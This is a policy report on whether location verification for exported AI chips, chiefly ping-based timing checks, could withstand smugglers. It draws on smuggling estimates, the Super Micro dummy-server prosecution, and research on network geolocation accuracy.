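# Can Location Verification for AI Chips Withstand Smugglers Who Fake It?

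## Why regulators want to locate AI chips, and what a smuggler has to fake

Location verification is any method of confirming that an exported AI chip is where its owner says it is. Interest in it has grown because the United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips, above all to China, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that location checks would help enforcement at a feasible cost, but that policymakers have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. One problem is that a smuggler who expects a check will try to fake a passing result.

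### The chips and the controls on them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations in parallel, as training and running an AI model requires. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia, including the H100, the later H200 and the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Data centres usually buy chips already installed in servers, which are rack-mounted computers that commonly hold eight such chips along with memory and networking. The export controls are based on the chips' computing power, but a customs form or an inspector's list may describe only the server.

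The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It first imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the years since as a steady but uneven expansion.

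The rules have also loosened at times. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS reviews applications for licences to ship the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" (the regulators' score for computing power) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. More powerful chips remain off limits. The rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what customers in the United States have received. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Erich Grunewald (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales.

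In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its export controls again with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The stated reason is a higher than normal risk of diversion, which is the movement of a controlled item to a destination or user without authorization. Chips for companies headquartered in the US are exempt, subject to reporting.

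The same rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, a business that was generally legal before. Location checks do not help here, because rented chips stay where their owner says they are. This is a large gap. Grunewald reckons that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

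### From the designer to the user

In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, described two features of the trade that make diversion easier. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so American officers have few chances to notice or stop a diverted shipment. Designers also often do not sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will run it, and it can be diverted at each sale.

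A chip designer can lose track of its chips even when it wants to stop a sale. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire discusses Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive AI chips from other Nvidia customers.

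BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks, which are government visits to confirm that an exported item is with its declared user. Feldgoise thinks these methods do catch smugglers but are struggling with AI chips, and that no enforcement effort could stop every diversion. The realistic aim is to break up large smuggling rings. Location verification would help by giving investigators a lead when a chip turns up in the wrong place or doesn't turn up at all.

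### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China, so the available figures are estimates. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025 but doesn't name its source. The closest published match is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Its median estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range of 211,000 to about 1.09 million. Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI also gives the total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. The median on that measure is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

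Epoch AI reached the figure by blending two estimates. The first adds up the chip diversion cases in US indictments and investigative journalism, then adjusts the total for allegations that may be false and for smuggling that nobody has noticed. Its median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second estimates resales by multiplying the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each one probably handles, and its median is about 700,000.

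The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but both rely on weak evidence. The diversion method depends on the share of smuggling that has come to light, which Epoch AI assumed to be anywhere from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. It based that median partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no one has measured the rate for chips. Two allegations, one against employees of the server maker Super Micro and one against Megaspeed, also account for about nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents in the list of cases, and Megaspeed denies smuggling anything.

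Other estimates are of the same order, but they are not fully independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of around 140,000, and described this as an extrapolation from known cases. Epoch AI drew on the CNAS method for the resale part of its estimate. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents for all smuggling through 2025.

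Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, also for Epoch AI, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' figures seldom match exactly even for honest trade, because customs offices value and classify goods differently, so the gap is a warning sign rather than a measure of smuggling. But false declarations are a plausible explanation for a gap this large.

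Malaysian customs officers have found servers with AI chips declared as components. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reported that officers seized 72 server units in June that were declared as "computer components" and bound for another Asian destination (the headline value is in Singapore dollars). In October, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), officers stopped servers declared as electric components. Servers exported under such descriptions would not appear in the export figures for servers.

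The research organization C4ADS worked from documents that name particular chips. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, its report, describes three routes:

| Route | Main evidence | What C4ADS found |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions | Chinese government records, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | Trade data, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million |
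| Companies with opaque ownership | Corporate records | Megaspeed, with $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports, has owners who may have ties to China |

The first two rows are tiny compared with Epoch AI's estimate, and Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since they include only chips that the available paperwork mentions explicitly. The third row is far larger, but it is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, including chips that may never have left Southeast Asia.

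Official inquiries have not settled the question either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress in early December 2026, and McGuire wrote afterwards that the hearings had failed at their most important task, finding out how many chips had gone to China.

### What a location check depends on

Whatever technology it uses, a location check links five things: a record of the item and where it should be; a mark, such as a serial number, that ties the item to the record; the item itself; the place where it actually is; and the people who inspect, maintain the record and report what they find. If any of these is false, the check can pass while the chip is in another country.

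*Relabelling* is putting one item's serial number or markings on another. Even an honest inspector with accurate records may then be checking the wrong machine. In written testimony to the House science committee in 2025, Gregory Allen cited a finding by the news outlet The Information that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers.

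A *decoy* is a replica or lesser item that a smuggler leaves in place of the real one to satisfy a check. The smuggler fakes the item itself. US prosecutors allege that dummy servers were decoys in the Super Micro case.

*Insider collusion* is help from someone the check relies on, such as an employee, an auditor or a record keeper. It is the hardest of these frauds to contain, because people handle every other link in the check at some point. To address this risk, the CSET report recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the tracking system's servers, so that no company with an interest in the result controls the check.

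The record can also be wrong even if no one tampers with anything during the check. The Malaysian seizures involved false descriptions on customs papers. A chip may change hands several times after export, leaving the original entry out of date, which is why CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be. Electronic location methods try to test the remaining link, the place, directly.

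### Reading a failure rate

A check's quality depends on its detection rate, the share of real violations it catches, and its false-alarm rate, the share of honest cases it wrongly flags. A regulator cannot work out the detection rate for any of these frauds from the check's own results, because the violations it missed look just like honest cases.

Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 exported chips. In one case, smugglers have diverted 200 of them and the check is fairly good. In another, they have diverted 400 and the check is half as good.

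| | Fewer diverted, better check | More diverted, worse check |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 200 | 400 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Diverted chips flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Honest chips flagged | 98 | 96 |
| Total failed checks | 218 | 216 |
| Diverted chips missed | 80 | 280 |

About 2.2% of chips fail the check in both cases. Even if investigators follow up every flag and clear all the honest owners, they confirm 120 diversions either way, but the number of undetected diversions is three and a half times higher in the second case. The rate of failed checks is therefore a poor guide to the rate of undetected fraud. It can suggest too much fraud as well as too little, since nearly half of the flags in this example are false alarms.

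The same arithmetic explains why smuggling volumes are uncertain. Confirmed cases give only a minimum. Feldgoise compares the problem to an iceberg and notes that it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of it is under water. The true total is twice what investigators have found if half is hidden, and ten times as much if 90% is. To learn a detection rate, regulators would have to run the check on items whose true state is already known, or recheck a random sample by a more reliable method, and they seldom do either.

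Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed shows that even a very large shortfall in a chip check can be hard to interpret. As Grunewald recounts, Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia looked for them late that year, at the US government's request, and found about 86,000, leaving more than a third unaccounted for. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips by visiting additional warehouses, but it has not said how many it found there.

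US officials still suspect that some of the chips went to China. Later visits may have accounted for the missing 50,000, or they may have missed something, and there isn't enough public information to tell which. It also matters that Nvidia was auditing a large buyer of its own products. McGuire sees the case as an example of the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies.

Proposals for locating AI chips address different parts of the problem. Ping-based location verification measures how long a chip's signed reply takes to reach a trusted computer, called a landmark server, to work out the farthest away the chip could be. Attestation, a cryptographic proof of identity, relies on a secret key inside the chip, while Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences instead. Seals and protective enclosures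 guard the hardware, and human inspectors can visit it. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification. Regulators and traders have already faced relabelling, decoys and insider collusion when using serial numbers on medicine packs, certificates for diamonds, and government visits to buyers of dual-use machinery. Those trades have a longer record of how often the checks fail.

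## The Super Micro dummy-server case

One prosecution in New York gives an unusually detailed picture of how smugglers may fake a check on AI chips. Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert these servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

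Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the claims against them are still allegations. Prosecutors give their account in a U.S. Department of Justice press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* adds details from the indictment. Neither the release nor the indictment names Super Micro, which is not a defendant, but the company confirmed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the three men were associated with it.

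### The pass-through buyer

Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

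The servers contained Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips, and nobody involved had a licence to send them there. According to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the indictment alleges that the conspiracy began around October 2023, the month Washington tightened its chip controls.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all of its purchases, though news reports often give it as the value of the diverted goods. The March release gives a value for only one batch of diverted servers, which went to China over roughly three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. That batch was worth at least $510 million, about a fifth of Company-1's purchases over the two years. By that account, the total diverted was somewhere between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

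The account was also important to the seller. The Wire China (2026) calculates that Company-1 provided one in every 20 dollars of Super Micro's revenue from 2024 to 2025, so a compliance team that held up Company-1's orders would have delayed a lot of sales.

### What each check met

The first check was Super Micro's own approval of the orders. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records and messages to show that Company-1 was the end user, the company that would run the servers. The check relied entirely on what the buyer and the sales staff told Super Micro, and it failed to stop the sales.

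As the orders grew, Super Micro's export compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds removed, and that Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. The team had apparently asked whether the customer had room for them. If prosecutors are right, the holds had picked up a real problem but failed because a co-founder of the company and a manager in Taiwan were working against them.

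Prosecutors say that by the time auditors inspected the warehouses, the real servers had already gone to China and the defendants had replaced them with thousands of "dummy" servers, physical replicas that did not work. The release includes photographs of replicas that prosecutors say the group staged for a Super Micro audit in August 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the group allegedly organized a team on site to set up the replicas and arranged the team's meals.

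According to the indictment, Chang also worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. This makes it hard to judge how convincing the replicas were, because a friendly auditor might accept a poor copy. Whether anyone independent ever examined the replicas closely during a company audit is unclear from the public record.

The audits seem to have passed. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote to stakeholders in March 2026 that the individuals had deceived the company. Super Micro has an interest in presenting itself as a victim, but prosecutors also say the deception targeted its compliance team.

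The Commerce Department carried out the last check itself in December 2025, a post-shipment verification (an end-use check made after delivery) of Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors say that some of the replicas from the August audit reappeared at a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes before the inspection. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, AsiaOne reports.

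The alleged preparations combined relabelling with decoys. An inspector who only reads stickers has confirmed where the stickers are.

The release describes all this as "an attempt to pass" the inspection and does not give the result. The officer may have accepted the replicas, spotted them, or arrived already knowing about them. This is the most important gap in the record for judging how well physical inspections work, because the Commerce visit was the only check in the case run by anyone outside the company and its customer.

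| Check | What prosecutors say met it | Result, as far as the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's approval of orders | False records naming Company-1 as the end user | Deceived |
| Compliance holds on shipments | Insiders working to remove them; false leases | Overcome, since large sales continued |
| Company audits, including August 2025 | Replicas, managed access and a "friendly" auditor | Apparently deceived; how closely anyone looked is unclear |
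| Commerce Department inspection, December 2025 | Replicas with moved stickers; false statements | Unclear |

Inspectors who recognized the replicas could have established that the servers were missing, but the chips would already have been in China for months. Prosecutors date the $510 million batch to no later than mid-May 2025, three months before the August audit and about seven months before the Commerce visit.

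### How the scheme came to light

The Justice Department's account does not make clear what first drew investigators' attention. The March release credits the FBI and BIS but mentions no tip, informant or failed inspection. The evidence it cites includes the camera footage and the defendants' messages on encrypted apps, but it does not explain how investigators obtained either.

The investigation may well have begun before the Commerce inspection. Prosecutors filed the indictment under seal on March 17, 2026, about three months after the inspection, which is quick for a case involving billions of dollars, several countries and encrypted messages. Super Micro's compliance team had also been suspicious of Company-1 for some time, although nothing in the release indicates that the team went to the authorities.

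The order of events affects how much we can conclude from the case. If the December visit exposed the scheme, the case is a success for government inspections, but if investigators were already watching Company-1, it is poor evidence of how often an ordinary end-use check would catch a decoy.

### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan federal court on October 8, 2026, as part of a deal with prosecutors. He admitted four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, conspiring to smuggle goods out of the country, conspiring to defraud the United States, and obstructing justice. The March indictment had not included the obstruction charge. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

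Sun's plea establishes that there was a conspiracy to send servers to China and that Sun took part in it. It does not prove anything against Liaw or Chang, whose roles a jury would have to decide separately. News reports of the plea list the offences but not the individual acts, so the details of the replicas and stickers still come mainly from the indictment and the camera footage.

Liaw's trial was due to begin in November 2026. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it has moved to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (an order to produce evidence in a criminal inquiry) that might be relevant to the defence. Patel was writing for a small business site, and the date may change again.

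On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that supersedes the earlier one. It adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that the conspirators diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose chips Nvidia had trouble locating in 2025 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as a Chinese electronics executive. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* that Chang and Shao are both fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Nvidia in this indictment.

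The new charges connect two cases that had looked separate, which may affect estimates of how many chips have reached China. The allegations about Super Micro employees and Megaspeed account for most of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of known diversions, and they could overlap if some of the Super Micro servers were meant for Megaspeed's customers. The charges do not show whether the chips Megaspeed imported under its own name stayed in Southeast Asia.

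Super Micro has cut ties with the three men linked to it, and Liaw has left the board. Its independent directors opened an inquiry in April 2026 under Scott Angel, the lead independent director, and Tally Liu, who chairs the audit committee. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which hired the consultancy AlixPartners to do forensic accounting. The inquiry covers the conduct in the indictment and the company's trade compliance programme more generally.

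Both firms report directly to Angel and Liu rather than to management, which matters because one of the accused was a senior executive as well as a director. Constantin reports that in August the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. That statement does not cover people who have since left.

### Other chip prosecutions

In another alleged scheme, checks before the sale were enough. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, also from March 2026, prosecutors allege that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English used the names of Thai companies to order servers that they meant to send to China. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China. Of the 750, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China.

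The seller, a Californian hardware company, planned a compliance review. English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the emails, and the company replied that Zheng's firm was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied in. The chip designer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The sale fell through, as did a second order for 500 servers in 2024. The charges are unproven.

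The Thai order was small beside Company-1's purchases. Company-1's $2.5 billion would buy around 11,000 servers at the Thai order's average price of about $227,000, though the real number is probably lower because servers with newer chips tend to cost more. But the two schemes began in much the same way, with a Southeast Asian company named as the buyer and false assurances about the destination. The clearest difference is that prosecutors describe no accomplice inside the seller in the Thai case. When the seller's staff became suspicious, nobody senior tried to quiet their concerns.

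In Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors said that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels on chips with those of a company that appeared to be fake. The new labels concealed what the goods were as they left the country, whereas the stickers on the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly meant to convince an inspector that the real servers had never left the warehouse.

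Taiwan also indicted nine people in August who allegedly helped forge documents to cover up illegal exports of servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. They reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* identifies the chips as B300s, a model not included in the New York indictment, so the two prosecutions may concern at least partly different goods.

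Counting the frauds across these four cases gives small numbers:

| Fraud | Cases | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 2 of 4 | Super Micro, Operation Gatekeeper |
| Decoys | 1 of 4 | Super Micro |
| Insider collusion | 2 of 4 | Super Micro, Taiwan |
| None of these | 1 of 4 | Thai orders |

The tally covers only what prosecutors have described in public, and it is too small to support a rate. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company in October 2026 over more than $300 million of servers sent to China. The tally leaves this case out because the value of the goods doesn't show which frauds, if any, were involved. It also leaves out the copied serial numbers that The Information reported, because they came from a news report and not a prosecution.

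The figures partly reflect how far each scheme got. A smuggler needs a decoy only when someone is coming to inspect, and the Thai orders collapsed before there was anything to inspect. Decoys may therefore become more common if inspections do. Insider collusion is probably undercounted because a dishonest employee or auditor can stop a case from ever reaching a prosecutor. False paperwork, which is not one of the three frauds, appears in at least three of the four cases and made up almost all of the alleged scheme in the Thai case.

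### What a reply from the chip would have tested

A location check that times a signed reply from a running chip would have tested the label, the server and the location, all of which the conspirators allegedly faked in the warehouse. A replica that does not work cannot reply, and moving a sticker does not change the key inside a chip. The real chips could have replied from China, but probably too slowly to pass as chips in Southeast Asia if the trusted server was near the warehouse. The check would not have revealed that Company-1 was buying for someone else or that its leases were false. It also would not have helped much if the people receiving the results could set a failure aside, as Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to do with the compliance holds. Company-1 also claimed to be storing the servers, and a real server that is switched off in a box cannot reply either. If thousands of servers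 had not replied, that would have been a good reason to open some boxes, but not proof that the chips were gone.

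## Locating a chip by timing its replies

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers a message within a few milliseconds must be near the sender, regardless of the address on its export papers. The founding proposal for AI chips is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It draws on older research on checking where cloud companies store their customers' data.

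### What happens in a timed check

The basic exchange has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends the signed reply back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the identity on record for that chip.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

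The number must be new each time, or an old reply would pass. The landmark does all the timing, so the chip does not need an accurate clock.

The signal covers the distance twice, once in each direction. If c is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, then:

distance ≤ c × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows at most 150 km between the landmark and the chip. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away, in Singapore, southern Malaysia or the nearby Indonesian islands. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not answer in under about 17 milliseconds.

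A regulator could accept slower replies than that. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so any reply in under about 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the whole Chinese mainland. But a chip in Bangkok would fail this test, because light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and takes at least 14 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Bangkok and back. Bangkok would need its own landmark. For this reason, IAPS suggests several landmarks for each region far from restricted countries, such as South America and Western Europe, but roughly one per major city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia.

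An unsigned and undated design paper with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes the practical steps. It draws on interviews with seven academics, who may not share its views. A GPU generally cannot run the exchange by itself, so the server's main processor passes the messages along. That processor must be able to relay signatures but not make them. The chip's owner also has to let the landmark's messages through the firewall, which would normally block them.

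Several landmarks near the chip's claimed location each measure how long the chip takes to reply, typically 20 times, and keep the fastest time. Congestion and detours can only add time, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. That limit is the radius of a circle around the landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The paper recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip.

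Processing time in the server also increases the distance limit. If producing the signature took 10 milliseconds, the limit would grow by 1,500 km, which would spoil most of the tests above. The landmark could subtract a typical processing time, but the result would then depend on an assumption about the hardware as well as on physics.

One advantage of the method's coarseness is that it reveals little about the owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that the landmark usually learns only a very imprecise location. It also describes a version in which a secure device itself times the exchange and reports only that it is in an allowed area.

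### Why a slow reply proves little

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) explains that whoever controls the machine can make a reply slower but cannot make it faster than the signal can travel. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, while a slow one could mean that the chip is distant, that it is nearby on a poor connection, or that its owner is deliberately adding delay.

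Connections are often slow even when no one tampers with them. IAPS cites an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Internet traffic follows commercial agreements between networks rather than the shortest path. IAPS also gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York, which could travel about 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km.

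IAPS works through a case with real ping data. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, the one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds. If the company has resold it to a buyer in Shanghai, the time is 24.24 milliseconds. IAPS multiplies these times by the speed of light in fibre. The table adds the stricter calculation, which uses the speed in a vacuum:

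| Speed assumed | Limit for the Tokyo chip | Limit for the Shanghai chip |
|---|---|---|
| Light in fibre (200,000 km/s) | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Light in a vacuum (300,000 km/s) | about 1,400 km | about 7,270 km |

With the fibre speed, the check correctly rules out China for the Tokyo chip but not for the Shanghai chip, which therefore needs investigating. With the vacuum speed, the Shanghai chip still fails, but the regulator would also flag the Tokyo chip's honest owner, because Shanghai is only about 1,370 km from Osaka.

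After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne guessed that honest chips might fail the vacuum limit in more than half of cases. They call the estimate tentative, and it depends heavily on where the landmarks are. A landmark in Tokyo would easily clear the Tokyo chip at either speed. The vacuum limit gives the strongest guarantee, but a regulator who wants to use it without many false alarms has to pay for more landmarks.

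A third option is to measure how delay relates to distance. In the unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips*, landmarks time their connections to one another and fit a curve that about 95% of the measurements fall below. This gives smaller circles than the physical limits do. But the curve describes ordinary internet connections, and about 5% of measurements fall above it even when nobody is cheating.

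IAPS distinguishes between using timing to estimate a chip's unknown location and using it only to confirm that the chip is not in a restricted country. The second use matters more for export controls and is much easier, because a single fast reply from a well-placed landmark is enough.

### What researchers have measured

Most accuracy figures come from research on locating ordinary computers on the internet. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* reports that Kohls and Diaz, in a 2022 paper on decentralized networks, located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 computers. It also reports that Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States in 2024 with 450 landmarks. IAPS cites work by Ma and colleagues that reduced the median error to under 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed.

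These results would be accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Hong Kong, but not always to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, and a median error of 100 km means half of the estimates are off by more than that. Europe and the United States have dense, well-connected networks, so the same methods may do worse in parts of Southeast Asia.

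Alpay and Alpay measured AI chips in rented cloud machines. They timed connections from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices in known locations, then tested whether the results were consistent with the advertised data centre and with a list of wrong sites around the world.

| Run | Devices that responded | Tightest circle | Wrong sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 10 |
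| B200 | 169, of which 168 used | 79 km | 11 of 11 |
| V100, an older chip | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |

The paper gives the first result as 9 of 11, but the eleventh site in its list is the true one. The wrong site that passed was Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia. Alpay and Alpay resolved the error by checking which network the machine's internet address belonged to, but IAPS regards this kind of evidence as easy to fake.

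The later runs were much better because a measuring device happened to be nearby. The fastest reply from the B200's host took 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the host within 79 km of the device if the signal travelled at fibre speed, or about 118 km if it travelled at vacuum speed. Combining all the measurements put the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre, and the V100 within 270 km.

Each perfect score in the last two rows comes from a single machine that was where its provider advertised, with nobody trying to disguise its location, so the scores are not detection rates. The candidate sites were spread around the globe, which made most of them easy to reject. The measurements also timed the host computer's internet connection, without a signed reply from the chip, so they test whether timing can locate a machine but not the whole exchange.

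Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) reports that the signed exchange worked on Nvidia's H100 in a demonstration that used rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the prototype rudimentary. Neither account gives an error rate. The demonstration shows that an existing chip can answer a timed challenge without new hardware, but it gives little indication of how a check would perform across thousands of data centres.

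Nobody appears to have published a large trial in which people try to defeat the method on real AI chips. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on general internet geolocation. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delay moved a machine's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

That is a poor result, but Gill and colleagues were misleading a system that estimates where a machine is, which is the harder of IAPS's two uses. A system that only checks whether a chip is within a certain distance cannot be misled in the same way, because extra delay makes the chip look farther away. The failure rate of that simpler check against a determined smuggler is still unknown.

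### GPS and network addresses

GPS is an alternative that can locate a phone to within a few metres. However, satellite signals often do not get through the walls of a data centre, and the receiver has no good way to check that they are genuine. IAPS notes that researchers have steered a yacht off course with false GPS signals, and that another team built a working demonstration for about $200.

A chip could also report its internet address, or nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts. IAPS considers these methods insecure too, because they depend on public systems with a long history of manipulation. A virtual private network, for example, can make a device appear to be in another country.

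| Method | Typical precision, according to IAPS | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 m | Easy to imitate; weak indoors |
| Wi-Fi and phone masts | 50 to 500 m in most cities | Insecure systems; usually needs an added antenna |
| Timed replies | 10 to 1,000 km | Coarse; needs a network of landmarks |

GPS is far more precise than timing a chip's replies, and it may be good enough when the chip's owner has little reason to cheat. Timing is more useful against smugglers because it is harder to fake.

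The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests adding authenticated satellite signals, which the European system Galileo offers, to timing checks at data centres near a restricted border. The owner would have to cooperate by installing an antenna.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that uses timing to estimate location. In December 2025, according to Fudzilla's account of a Reuters story, an Nvidia official said a new tool would use the delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers to estimate roughly where the chip was. Nvidia's blog post presented the software mainly as a way to keep data centres running well by tracking power use, errors and overheating. Customers could choose to install it, and the program that runs on their machines would be open source.

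Nvidia had reason to play down tracking. TechInformed reports that China's internet regulator had summoned the company that July over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. PC Guide quotes Nvidia as saying that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Converge Digest says the software can only read data, not change a chip's settings. It could therefore report a chip in the wrong country but not switch it off.

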